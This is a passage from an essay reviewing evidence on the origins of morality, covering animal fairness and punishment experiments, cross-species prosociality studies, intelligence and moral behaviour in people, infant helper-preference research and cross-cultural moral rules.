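In all these experiments a person or a machine is unfair, whereas the ultimatum game lets one animal be unfair to another. In the human version, one player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who wanted only money would accept any offer above zero, but people routinely refuse offers below 20 per cent, and proposers typically offer 40 to 50 per cent.

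Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007), in *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game*, tested 11 chimpanzees on a simpler version of the game. The proposer chose between two trays, each holding a dish of raisins for each player, and pulled one halfway. The responder could pull it the rest of the way so that both could eat, or leave it for a minute, after which the experimenter took the food away. One tray always held eight raisins for the proposer and two for the responder (8/2), and the split on the other varied.

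| Other tray | Proposer chose 8/2 | Responder refused 8/2 | Responder refused the other tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 75% | 5% | 0% |
| 2/8 | 87% | 7% | 0% |
| 8/2 (no real choice) | 100% | 11% | n/a |
| 10/0 | 54% | 14% | 44% |

People refuse an 8/2 split most often when the proposer could have offered 5/5, and least often when the only alternative was 10/0. They seem to judge the offer partly by what else the proposer could have done. The chimpanzees accepted nearly every offer, and the slight variation in their refusals was in the opposite direction from people's.

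They also accepted more than half of the offers that gave them nothing, which makes their other acceptances harder to interpret. In a separate check, chimpanzees pulled a rod about 36 per cent of the time even though it brought them no food. Animals that find it this hard not to pull will seldom refuse an offer, even one they strongly resent.

The responders' calmness is better evidence that they did not resent the offers. They had tantrums or made threatening displays in fewer than 2 per cent of trials, and one chimpanzee was responsible for all of them. The same animals had done so 40 per cent of the time in an earlier experiment in which they lost food they already had.

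In 2013 Darby Proctor and colleagues reported that chimpanzees made more generous offers. The proposer chose between two tokens, one worth equal rewards to both animals and the other worth more to the proposer. Proposers tended to choose the equal token when they needed their partner's cooperation to exchange it for food, but preferred the unequal one when the partner had no say.

The two studies differ only on proposers, since Proctor's responders did not refuse selfish offers either. The proposers' generosity is therefore puzzling, because they had no refusals to learn from. The tokens may account for some of the difference. A chimpanzee choosing between trays has the bigger pile of raisins right in front of it, whereas one choosing between tokens is choosing food only indirectly, and chimpanzees also seemed kinder with tokens in Horner's food-giving test. Proctor's chimpanzees also may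 not have fully understood what each token was worth.

In *Theft in an ultimatum game*, Kaiser, Jensen and colleagues (2012) let chimpanzee and bonobo proposers steal from the responder's portion before the responder decided whether to accept. The proposers stole consistently, but the responders still accepted whatever was left as long as it was more than nothing. A proposer who fears refusal has a selfish reason to be fair, but a responder's willingness to lose food over a bad offer would suggest a standard of fairness. No ape in these three experiments reliably showed that willingness.

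### Returning favours

Apes respond to how others have treated them when they can repay in kind. Benozio, House and Tomasello (2023), in *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively*, first confirmed that great apes do not spontaneously swap food. They then led ten chimpanzees and two bonobos to believe that another ape had deliberately passed them food. These apes gave food in return about 75 to 80 per cent of the time, as often as four-year-old children did. They also withheld food from an ape that had given them none, but less consistently than the children.

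Another experiment suggests that chimpanzees take account of the risk a partner runs in doing them a favour. Martin Schmelz and colleagues let one chimpanzee either take a guaranteed reward for itself or give it up and let a second chimpanzee choose between feeding only itself and feeding both. The second chimpanzee was more likely to feed both when the first appeared to have taken this risk, although the researchers had rigged the first chimpanzee's choice so that the risk wasn't real.

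This fits Trivers's idea that something like gratitude regulates exchanges, although a simpler liking for whoever was recently nice would produce the same behaviour. Chimpanzees' sharing after joint work is harder to interpret. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* discusses an experiment in which chimpanzees begged more after cooperating and got somewhat more food as a result. The difference was not statistically significant.

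In follow-up studies, chimpanzees watched others being generous or selfish to a third animal. Unlike the animals in the models of reputation, they did not then favour the generous ones. These chimpanzees kept track of what others had done to them, but showed little sign of responding to how others treated a third animal.

### Punishing thieves

Third-party punishment, in which a bystander punishes someone for an act that did not harm the bystander, is the negative counterpart of favouring such helpers. Punishment matters a great deal among people. Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt (2014), in *The emergence of human prosociality*, describe games in which players contribute to a shared pot. Contributions soon fall, but they stay high if players can pay to punish those who give too little.

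Chimpanzees take revenge. In *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful* (2007), Jensen, Call and Tomasello reported experiments in which a chimpanzee could knock away food that another was about to eat. It did so if the other had stolen the food from it, but not merely because the other had food and it had none. This matches the tantrums over lost food and the calm over bad offers.

Riedl, Jensen and colleagues (2012), in *No third-party punishment in chimpanzees*, then asked whether chimpanzees would do the same for someone else. National Geographic's *Unlike humans, chimpanzees only punish when they've been personally wronged* describes the experiment. Thirteen chimpanzees took turns in three roles, in cages around a central space. The "victim" worked food down through a puzzle box by moving sliders. The "thief" could pull a rope to drag the food to its own cage. The "actor" could then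 pull another rope to open a trapdoor and drop the stolen food out of the thief's reach. The actor could never get the food itself, so it gained nothing by punishing.

Dominant chimpanzees punished subordinates that stole food from them. When the thief stole from another chimpanzee, the chimpanzee controlling the trapdoor opened it no more often than when the experimenter had taken the food away. It made no difference whether the victim was a close relative, or whether the chimpanzee controlling the trapdoor was a high-ranking animal of the kind that polices fights.

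De Waal accepts that the chimpanzees could have punished the thief but thinks the test may have little to do with their normal lives, because chimpanzees seldom have a chance to remove another's food without getting it themselves. But dominant chimpanzees did use the trapdoor against animals that had robbed them, so they understood what it did and were willing to use it, which somewhat weakens his objection. De Waal also recalls that early experiments wrongly suggested that chimpanzees do not help each other spontaneously, which is a good reason to be cautious about any negative result from 13 animals. A single stolen meal may also be too small a wrong to provoke an onlooker.

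In the Yerkes experiment, bystanders mostly sided with the worker against the thief. Riedl's result can be reconciled with this if the Yerkes bystanders were reacting to violence rather than theft, because Riedl's thief could not touch its victim.

### Cleaner fish

Cleaner fish, which are small reef fish, seem to offer a clearer case of punishment. They eat parasites off larger fish, known as clients, but prefer the clients' mucus. A bite of mucus hurts the client, which may then leave. Cleaners often work in pairs, and when the female bites a client, the male chases her. Some biologists call this third-party punishment because she bit the client, not the male.

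In 2010 Nichola Raihani and colleagues tested pairs of cleaner fish in the laboratory, using a plastic plate as the client. The plate held fish flakes, which stood for parasites, and prawn, which stood for mucus and which the fish preferred. As soon as either fish ate prawn, the experimenters took the plate away. Males chased females that had ended the meal by eating prawn, and those females were less likely to eat prawn the next time.

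The bite harms the client, but it also harms the male, who loses his meal when the client leaves. Raihani's group found that males gained food from the females' improved behaviour, and later found that males punished females more severely for driving off a more valuable client. These results are what one would expect if males punish to protect their own food supply. Males may also object to biting for some other reason, but the results can be explained without assuming that they do.

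The female's bite affects the male very directly, so his chasing her falls short of the bystander's judgement that a moral code requires. Perfect disinterest would be too strict a standard for the fish, since people who punish on others' behalf often have something at stake too, such as a reputation for standing up to cheats. Riedl's chimpanzees were real bystanders, and they did not punish the thief. In a comparable test for the fish, the female would bite a client that the male could see but could never feed from, and researchers would record whether he still chased her.

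## Whether more intelligent species and people behave more morally

Intelligence and good conduct do not go together in any simple way. Chimpanzees have far larger brains than cleaner fish, but the chimpanzees left alone animals that stole from others, while male cleaner fish chased females that drove a client away. Still, Darwin expected a social animal with a human-like intellect to acquire a moral sense, and many people assume that more intelligent creatures behave better.

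That assumption treats three different things as one. Cognitive capacity includes memory, planning, self-control and perspective-taking. A prosocial disposition is a readiness to help. Moral sophistication means judging conduct by general standards and acting on those judgements. A confidence trickster who befriends lonely pensioners has plenty of cognitive capacity but little readiness to help. A toddler who offers a crying adult her blanket is ready to help but could not state a principle. A magistrate who rules fairly but cheats on his taxes judges by general standards without acting on them.

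### Morality as a by-product of intelligence

In *The Difference of Being Human*, the biologist Ayala (2010) argues that moral judgement is a consequence of high intelligence. He attributes the capacity to judge actions right or wrong to human biology, and moral codes to culture. In the same way, biology gives people the capacity for language but does not determine whether they speak Spanish or Chinese.

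Ayala argues that moral judgement requires three abilities, which he illustrates with a shooting. The person holding the gun must be able to foresee that pulling the trigger will kill, must be able to value one outcome above another, and must be free not to pull it. Ayala thinks natural selection favoured the underlying intelligence because it helped our ancestors make tools, since someone shaping a knife has to picture the cutting it will do later. Moral judgement then arose with that intelligence, much as feathers seem to have evolved for warmth and later served for flight. Biologists call a trait that takes on a new function in this way an exaptation.

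Ayala doubts that selection favoured moral judgement directly, because judging an action, unlike performing it, seems unlikely to affect survival. This is the weakest step in his argument, because in the models of partner choice and reputation, an animal that judges its neighbours accurately ends up with better partners. Ayala does allow that moral judgement could have become useful later by making groups more cooperative.

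He also rejects the theory that early moral customs favoured genes for moral emotions, which then supported richer customs. He thinks this would have produced a more uniform morality than we find. But his own comparison with language weakens this point, because languages differ enormously and selection may still have favoured the ability to learn them.

Ayala's view predicts that no other living species has even the beginnings of morality, because the necessary abilities appear only past a threshold of intelligence, just as water heats gradually but boils at 100°C. It also implies that anyone with the three abilities can make moral judgements. It does not predict that more intelligent animals will be more helpful, since Ayala attributes animal helping to genes or training. Comparisons between species mostly test the more popular idea that intelligence increases kindness.

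### One task for fifteen primate species

The largest such comparison links unprompted helping to shared infant care. In *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014) gave the same task to 24 groups from 15 primate species, including lemurs, monkeys, apes and humans. The humans were 21 children in three Zurich kindergarten groups, and their teachers stayed out of the room.

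The apparatus was a board outside the cage with a handle at one end and food at the other. An animal that pulled the handle brought the food within reach of its companions. It couldn't take the food itself, because the food was more than two arm's lengths away and the board slid back when the animal let go. Each group had five sessions of 70 trials with food. In five further sessions, the experimenter only touched the empty bowl with a stick, to check whether the animals simply liked pulling. A group's score was the percentage of trials in which an animal delivered food during the last two food sessions, counting only animals that pulled significantly more often when there was food to deliver.

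Burkart and colleagues then compared how well different features of a species predicted its score. In the table, the best predictor has a value of 0, and higher values mean a worse fit. Statisticians usually treat a gap of more than 10 as very strong evidence against the worse model.

| Predictor | Without humans | With humans |
|---|---|---|
| Shared infant care | 0 | 0 |
| Pair bonds | 16.0 | 19.2 |
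| Tolerance around food | 18.4 | 20.8 |
| Brain size | 19.9 | 29.3 |
| Strong bonds between females | 20.5 | 24.3 |
| Cooperative hunting | 23.6 | 29.4 |
| Strong bonds between males | 23.8 | 29.4 |

Shared infant care predicted generosity much better than brain size did. Among the non-human species, those with bigger brains were slightly less generous, but this association disappeared once the analysis accounted for infant care. The most generous species were marmosets and their relatives the tamarins, whose brains are small even for their body mass, according to *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis*. The result is therefore good evidence that a primate can be generous without a large brain, but not that intelligence makes primates selfish.

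The lion tamarins delivered food in 98.6 per cent of trials in their last regular session. *Marmoset prosociality is intentional* describes similar behaviour in marmosets outside this task: an adult holding food calls the young and waits for them to come and take it. The adults do not seem to be showing off, since *Evolutionary Origins of Morality* reports that marmoset helpers offered infants more food when alone with them than when the rest of the family was present.

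The chimpanzees scored low but above zero. They do better when a partner asks for a particular tool, and meeting that request takes more insight than offering an insect to an infant. Chimpanzees may be better than marmosets at working out how to help but less inclined to do it.

However, the chimpanzee score came from a single zoo group. *Chimpanzees behave prosocially in a group-specific manner* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of three groups at a Zambian sanctuary, which were given a button that released fruit juice from a fountain about five metres away. A chimpanzee could not press the button and drink at the same time. The 29 animals that used it regularly pressed more when companions could drink than when the juice flowed where none of them could reach it. After about a third of the presses, the animal went over to the fountain, perhaps hoping for some juice,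 but pressing increased over the study even when those presses were excluded.

One of the three groups gave juice significantly more often than the other two, and a fourth group never took part. Since all four groups belonged to the same species, differences in brain size between species cannot explain this. Bonobos, which are reputed to be more peaceful than chimpanzees, did worse in the task with the board. In *Adult bonobos show no prosociality*, Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2022) tested one zoo group of 13. Three youngsters made a total of eight deliveries over five sessions, and the adults made none.

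### Corvids and parrots

Corvids (crows, ravens, magpies and their relatives) provide a second test. Many corvids solve problems about as well as apes do, and some species have helpers that feed other birds' young. In *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids*, Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues (2020) replaced the board with a seesaw. A bird that landed on one perch tipped food within reach of a second perch, but if it left to get some, all the birds lost the food.

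| Species | Helpers at the nest | Nests in colonies | Food delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure-winged magpie | Yes | Yes | 98% and 64% |
| Carrion crow | Yes | No | 57% |
| Jackdaw | No | Yes | 33% |
| Common raven | No | No | 21% |
| Large-billed crow | No | No | 16% |
| Rook | No | Yes | 2% |
| New Caledonian crow | Probably not | No | 70% and 0% |
| Siberian jay | No | No | 0% and 0% |

Where the table gives two figures, the researchers tested two groups. Species with helpers generally did well, as they did among primates. Ravens, which are among the best problem-solvers in the family, delivered much less food than the magpies. Horn and colleagues see no reason to think the less generous species are less intelligent, but they did not include a measure of intelligence in their analysis.

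Having helpers at the nest predicted generosity only in females, and colonial nesting predicted it only in males. The result for females held in just two of eight repeat analyses that each left out one species. Individual birds also had a large influence. In the generous three-member group of New Caledonian crows, a juvenile provided 95 per cent of the food. Only three of the 12 rooks got used to the apparatus, so their low score may reflect nervousness.

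Results from parrots make the pattern even less clear. Brucks, Dam and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the drivers of inter- and intraspecific differences in prosociality*, used the same seesaw to test one group from each of four species. Eclectus parrots, the only species of the four with helpers, delivered food in 98 per cent of trials, but blue-headed macaws did so in 94 per cent. African greys, known for their intelligence, came last with 25 per cent. When the researchers repeated the test some weeks later, the greys delivered food in 82.5 per cent of trials. In an earlier experiment, where one parrot could give another a token to exchange for food, greys had helped and blue-headed macaws had not.

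Brucks and colleagues also found that some birds had exploited the experiment's design. Every sixth trial let a bird feed itself, and during the control sessions two eclectus parrots and two galahs stepped on the perch repeatedly to make that trial come sooner. Without the two eclectus parrots, their group's deliveries across all sessions fell from 99 to 49 per cent of trials. Some of the apparent generosity may therefore have been clever self-interest, although leaving out two of five birds would lower the figure anyway.

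### Why species comparisons settle so little

Fifteen primate species provide fewer than fifteen independent tests, because related species can inherit the same traits from a common ancestor. Among primates, only humans and the family of marmosets and tamarins share infant care to this degree. If an ancestor of those monkeys evolved both shared care and generosity and passed them on together, three generous species may result from a single evolutionary event. Burkart and colleagues used a statistical method that allows for shared ancestry, but no method can increase the number of independent cases.

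The comparison also cannot show what caused what. Caring for other animals' infants may have made the monkeys generous, or generous monkeys may have found it easier to start sharing infant care. Living in close, tolerant families could have encouraged both. The kindergarten children fell close to the trend line for the other primates, as one would expect if shared care made humans generous too, but they had also grown up with adults who told them to share.

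Scores from a single task are a weak basis for ranking species. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes a different food-giving test in which five-year-old children did not choose the generous option, but chimpanzees, like seven-year-olds, did so under some conditions. Burkart's study also had only one group for 11 of its 15 species, and van Leeuwen's results show how misleading one group can be.

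Even a perfect correlation across species would not show whether more intelligent individuals within a species behave more morally. If large-brained species were more generous on average, the cleverest chimpanzee in a group could still be the meanest. None of these tasks measures whether an animal judges others by a standard, so the results neither support nor undermine Ayala's claim about moral judgement.

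### Intelligence and cooperation in people

In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), the economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos grouped students by their scores on a reasoning test and had them play repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Over time, the higher-scoring groups cooperated considerably more. The effect was strong in games where defecting brings an immediate gain and a later loss.

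The cleverer students may have been no kinder than the others. Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma serves a player's own long-term interests, and those students may have seen this sooner. This is still a benefit of intelligence, since people who understand their long-term interests treat each other better in many situations, but it doesn't protect anyone who cannot retaliate.

### Psychopathy

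Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves shallow emotion, lack of remorse, manipulation of others and antisocial behaviour. Because people with psychopathy can reason well, the disorder is a useful test of whether intelligence brings concern for others. In *A meta-analytic review of the Dark Triad–intelligence connection* (2013), Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues pooled earlier studies and found no consistent relationship between psychopathy and general mental ability. Psychopathy does not come from a lack of intelligence, and the brilliant psychopath of films is not typical.

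Psychologists once thought that psychopaths could not understand morality. Most people think hitting someone is wrong even where no rule forbids it, but that talking in class is wrong only because of a rule. In 1995 James Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other patients in British secure hospitals and found that the psychopaths barely made this distinction. They treated breaches of convention as seriously as moral wrongs, possibly because they were trying to look reformed.

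In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl removed the temptation to condemn everything by telling 109 prisoners how many of the listed acts belonged in each category. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores were no worse at sorting the acts, and those with higher IQs were better at it.

Later work suggests that moral reasoning in psychopathy is normal or close to it. A 2018 meta-analysis by Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld found only weak associations between psychopathy and unusual moral judgements. However, someone can learn which acts other people call wrong without accepting their standard, and a sorting task would not distinguish him from someone who does accept it.

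Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013), in *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy*, came closer to separating the ability to share others' feelings from the inclination to do so. They scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders as they watched films of hands caressing, hurting or rejecting each other. Brain areas involved in having such experiences responded less in the offenders than in other men. When the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt, the difference became much smaller. The offenders seemed able to share others' feelings to some extent but did not seem to do so by default. However, brain activity is only an indirect sign of feeling, and someone can share a person's feelings without caring about that person.

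These findings fit one part of Ayala's view and conflict with another. Many psychopaths have Ayala's three abilities (foreseeing consequences, ranking outcomes and choosing between actions) and can tell right from wrong, roughly as he would predict. But Ayala thinks human empathy exists because of advanced intelligence, and these psychopaths are intelligent but have little spontaneous empathy. He also defines moral behaviour as taking the effects on others into account "in a sympathetic way", and a person can have all three abilities without that sympathy.

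### Do ethics professors behave better?

Most people are not psychopaths, so perhaps careful moral reasoning improves the conduct of those who already care. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust have compared the conduct of ethics professors, who reason about morality for a living, with that of other academics, mostly on everyday matters.

In *Do ethicists steal more books?* (2009), Schwitzgebel checked which philosophy books were missing from leading academic libraries. Recent, fairly obscure ethics books were about 50 per cent more likely to be missing than comparable books in other areas of philosophy. Mainly specialists and advanced students would borrow such books, but this does not prove that ethicists took them, since the students could have. Schwitzgebel and Rust found from voting records in several American states that ethicists voted about as often as other professors.

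Their main study, *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), asked ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other subjects about their moral views and their behaviour. The three groups' answers differed most on eating meat from mammals.

| Group | Rated regularly eating it morally bad | Ate it at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
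| Other professors | 19% | 45% |

The ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but the groups did not differ significantly in what they had eaten. Schwitzgebel and Rust also sent the professors emails that appeared to come from students. Most professors in all three groups thought ignoring such emails was wrong, and each group answered about 60 per cent of them.

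Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and published the results in 2019. Ethicists again reported behaving no better than other professors on most issues. The exception was eating meat, which ethicists condemned more strongly and said they did less.

All these professors are highly educated, so the comparison provides little evidence about intelligence in general. It tests whether expertise in moral reasoning makes already clever people behave better, and it can detect only average differences. Some people may take up ethics because they find it hard to behave well. Studying it could then improve their behavior without making them behave better than their colleagues.

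Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) avoided that problem in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, an experiment that assigned 1,332 students to classes on either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. They then checked campus restaurant receipts, which were available for 495 students. The share of larger purchases that included meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent among students who had discussed meat, and stayed at 52 per cent in the other group. A follow-up study with different students found a similar fall. Moral argument can therefore change behaviour, at least modestly and for a while, although the researchers could not tell which part of the teaching caused the change.

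### What intelligence adds

Intelligence lets people foresee harm that they would miss with sympathy alone. A parent who knows how measles spreads can protect a stranger's baby by keeping a sick child at home. Intelligence also helps people act on what they foresee. *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation* (Zoh, Chang and Crockett, 2021) points out that humans are much better than other primates at waiting for a delayed reward. People can even plan for their own weakness, as a dieter does by not buying biscuits. Promises and contracts work similarly by making it harder to abandon other people when something more tempting comes along.

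Abstract thought also makes impartial comparison possible. A person can see that taking a larger share is unfair only if she thinks of her own claim and her neighbour's as claims of the same kind. Singer argues in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that this way of thinking tends to spread. A person who defends her conduct to others cannot just say that it suits her, and a reason that her neighbours can accept may also apply to strangers. This reasoning influences only people who want to be consistent and care whether their conduct is justified, so a psychopath could follow every step and still keep the larger share.

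With language, people can also turn such comparisons into explicit rules. They can teach a rule to someone who has never seen it broken, argue over exceptions, and repeal it if it proves cruel. Van Schaik and colleagues connect this ability to differences between cultures' moral codes, because people who negotiate and reflect on their rules can arrive at different ones. Judging by general standards, the first half of moral sophistication, would be very limited without language.

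Each of these abilities can also serve cruelty. In January 1942, fifteen senior Nazi officials met at Wannsee, in Berlin, to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. More than half of the officials held doctorates. The minutes list the number of Jews in each country and record a detailed discussion of how to classify people of mixed ancestry.

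## Evidence that human moral intuitions are inborn and shared

Psychologists have used puppet shows to test whether babies who cannot yet talk prefer characters who help others over characters who hinder them. These babies could not have learned moral rules in words, so if they have this preference, some part of moral judgement may develop without instruction. Anthropologists have looked for common moral rules in field reports from around the world. If people in every society approve of much the same conduct, the part that develops without instruction may belong to the whole species.

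### Helpers and hinderers

In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* that babies of six and ten months prefer a character who helps another to one who hinders it. Each baby watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a steep hill and fail. Sometimes a helper then pushed the climber up from below, or a hinderer pushed it back down. Once the baby had seen this often enough to lose interest, an experimenter offered it the helper and the hinderer. Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Other babies preferred the helper to a neutral character, and the neutral character to the hinderer.

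Goldman, in *origins of morality puppet show style*, quotes the three psychologists as calling the baby, who was not affected by the climber's success, an "unaffected, unrelated" third party. They consider this third-party status a crucial component of genuine moral judgement. Hamlin went further in *Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers*, arguing that people have an innate moral core that stays essentially intact throughout life and limits how later experience can shape their morality.

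In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, Damian Scarf and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation for babies' preference for the helper. The climber bounced up and down when it reached the top, and babies may simply like whatever goes with bouncing. When Scarf's team made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, after the hinderer had pushed it there, babies tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin (2015) replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* that babies need to see where the climber is trying to go to tell helping from hindering. In her follow-up experiments, babies' choices depended on whether the climber gazed towards the top, not on whether it bounced.

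Other laboratories then had trouble finding the effect at all. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) reports two failed attempts to replicate a related experiment in which a puppet struggles to open a box. In the original, 75 per cent of nine-month-olds chose the helper. For *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone ran the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and half of the infants (16 of 32) reached for the helper.

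The largest test came from ManyBabies, a consortium that repeats infant experiments in many laboratories at once. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), by Kelsey Lucca and colleagues, reports that 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 babies aged five and a half to ten and a half months, and kept the data from 567. In the hill scene, 49.34 per cent of the babies chose the helper. In a comparison scene, where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 55.85 per cent chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

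If nine in ten babies preferred the helper, as the 2007 results suggested, a study of this size would have detected that preference. The loss of 451 babies is a weakness, but infant studies always lose some to fussing and technical faults. The loss could hide a strong preference only if most of those babies would have chosen the helper.

### What defenders reply

Defenders of the original finding point out that the ManyBabies infants watched a video, while the babies in 2007 watched a live show. They also suspect that the hill scene is a poor way to elicit a preference. Members of the consortium, including Hamlin, write in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) that they could not tell whether the result reflected a missing preference, a poor method or some effect of the COVID-19 pandemic.

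Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, used a different scene, in which a toy bear drops its ball, one rabbit rolls it back, and another runs off with it. They chose this scene because a meta-analysis had found a larger effect with the ball than with the box. The babies watched recordings at home over a video call. Both rabbits then appeared on the screen for 30 seconds, and 22 of the 24 babies looked longer at the helper. On average, babies looked at the helper for about ten seconds and at the other rabbit for six and a half.

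This result supports the complaint about the hill but weakens the one about video, since these babies also watched a video. However, they were older than most of the ManyBabies infants, and the researchers measured where the babies looked instead of what they reached for.

Woo and colleagues also point out that meta-analytic estimates still show an overall preference for helpers when they include the failed replications. This is a good reason not to treat the ManyBabies result as final. But the pooled estimates rely on many small studies, which are easier to publish when they find an effect. A large study with its methods fixed in advance deserves more weight, at least for the hill scene. Many babies probably do prefer helpers in some scenes, but the preference is much weaker and less consistent than it looked in 2007.

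### Judging a character or tracking a friendship

People are rarely helpful every time, so judging character means weighing mixed evidence. In a second experiment with 48 babies, Woo and colleagues had one rabbit behave the same way four times and then do the opposite once. The other rabbit always helped or always hindered. On average, the babies looked somewhat longer at the rabbit that had helped more, but only 27 of the 48 did so, and one of the planned analyses showed no reliable preference. The babies also did not look longer when the rabbit changed its behaviour, so they may not have noticed. When the odd act came first instead of last, the babies showed no preference.

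It is also unclear what babies conclude from an act of help. A baby might think the helper is kind and would help anyone, or that the helper cares about this particular character. Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2026) compared these two possibilities in *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*.

Babies aged 14 and 15 months watched one character help a yellow figure push a boulder up a hill and another push it back down. Later, a wall blocked the yellow figure's path. Babies looked for 20.9 seconds when the character that had hindered the figure moved the wall and 17.2 seconds when the helper did, as if the hinderer's help surprised them. When an unfamiliar figure needed the wall moved, they looked for about the same time whichever character moved it.

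Babies may have lost track when the characters changed, and in another experiment they did not expect the helper to favour its old partner over a newcomer. But a different experiment gave evidence for the relationship interpretation. After seeing a helper put B's needs before A's, and C's before B's, babies seemed to expect it to put C's before A's.

On this reading, the baby is a bystander working out who is friends with whom, which is useful to any social animal, and it is not holding the hinderer to any standard. It could reach for the helper without thinking that the hinderer has done anything wrong, just as an adult might sit next to the friendlier of two strangers on a train.

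### Fairness and punishment in children

Older children show more of what a moral code requires. In 2011, Peter Blake and Katherine McAuliffe published an experiment in which one child could accept a division of sweets or tip all of them away. Four-year-olds often rejected a division that gave them one sweet and another child four, but accepted one that gave them four and the other child one. Children did not start to refuse the larger share as well until they were about eight.

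Children who refuse the smaller share of sweets could be acting out of envy. Refusing the larger share is better evidence of a standard that covers both children, because the child who refuses loses sweets and nobody benefits. Blake, McAuliffe and others ran the test in seven societies and reported in 2015 that children in all seven came to refuse the smaller share, though at different ages. But they found that older children refused the larger share only in the United States, Canada and Uganda.

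Children punish on others' behalf quite early, at least when adults set up the situation. Kenward and Östh (2012), in *Enactment of Third-Party Punishment by 4-Year-Olds*, describe an earlier study in which toddlers of about 20 months had to take a treat from one of two puppets and tended to take it from the one that had behaved badly. Because the toddlers had to choose one, the study shows which puppet they preferred to take from, but not whether they wanted to take from either.

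In a study of 32 Swedish four-year-olds by Kenward and Östh, two experimenters acted out a story in which one child doll attacked another without provocation. An adult doll then took away sweets and television from either the attacker or, unjustly, the victim. The experimenters retold the story up to the attack and let each child decide what the adult doll did next.

| Story the child had seen | Child punished or scolded the attacker | Child punished or scolded the victim |
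|---|---|---|
| Adult punishes the attacker | 34% of trials | 0% |
| Adult punishes the victim | 22% of trials | 14% |

Young children readily copy adults, even when the adult's action makes no sense, so it is striking that many children in the second row corrected the injustice when they could have repeated it. But half of the children never punished or scolded anyone, and most avoided the punisher when they could choose which adult doll to play. They had also had four years to learn what happens to children who hit, so their responses may not be inborn.

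In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) cites further evidence of early norms. Three-year-olds protest when a puppet does something differently from an adult, saying things like "No, it does not go like this!" Six-year-olds will give up something of their own to punish a child who divided things unequally between two others. So by the age of four to six, many children treat some conduct as wrong even when it does them no harm. These children are much older than the babies on whom the case for an innate core depends.

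### Seven rules in sixty societies

The psychologist Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues argue that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. Game theorists distinguish several such problems, and each should produce its own kind of moral rule. For example, two animals that want the same piece of food can avoid a harmful fight if the latecomer gives way to whichever had it first. People who face the same problem should come to value respect for property.

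Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested whether people everywhere approve of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour. They sampled 60 societies in six regions from an archive of ethnographies, the accounts anthropologists write after living with a community. Searches for passages on ethics and norms yielded 3,460 paragraphs. Two of the researchers read them all and marked each paragraph that presented one of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then read the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three discussed their differences until they agreed.

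| Behaviour | Paragraphs approving | Paragraphs disapproving | Societies where approval appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 214 | 0 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 0 | 44 |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 0 | 43 |
| Being brave | 101 | 0 | 32 |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 0 | 35 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 0 | 9 |
| Respecting property | 218 | 1 | 54 |

Curry and colleagues found 962 judgements, of which 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of others. Seven other paragraphs showed that people in Chuuk also valued property, so Curry and colleagues treat the exception as one value overriding another.

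The near-total absence of disapproval is strong evidence against the idea that a moral code can contain anything at all. The gaps in the table matter less than they seem to, because an ethnographer who never mentions bravery has not shown that people disapprove of it. Societies with more paragraphs in the archive also tended to show more of the seven.

But the researchers set a low bar for a moral judgement. A paragraph counted if it called the behaviour good, virtuous or a duty, and even the phrase "family loyalty" or "property rights" was enough. The approval could therefore have come from the ethnographer rather than the people described. The readers' first markings agreed only moderately overall and poorly on dividing resources, partly because the third reader had counted any kind of sharing.

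The headings are also very broad. Reciprocity includes both taking revenge for an injury and forgiving people who apologise, so a society of feuding clans and one of peacemakers could receive the same mark. Respect for property required only that people not steal within their own group. Curry and colleagues noted considerable variation in who could own what, and people could own other people.

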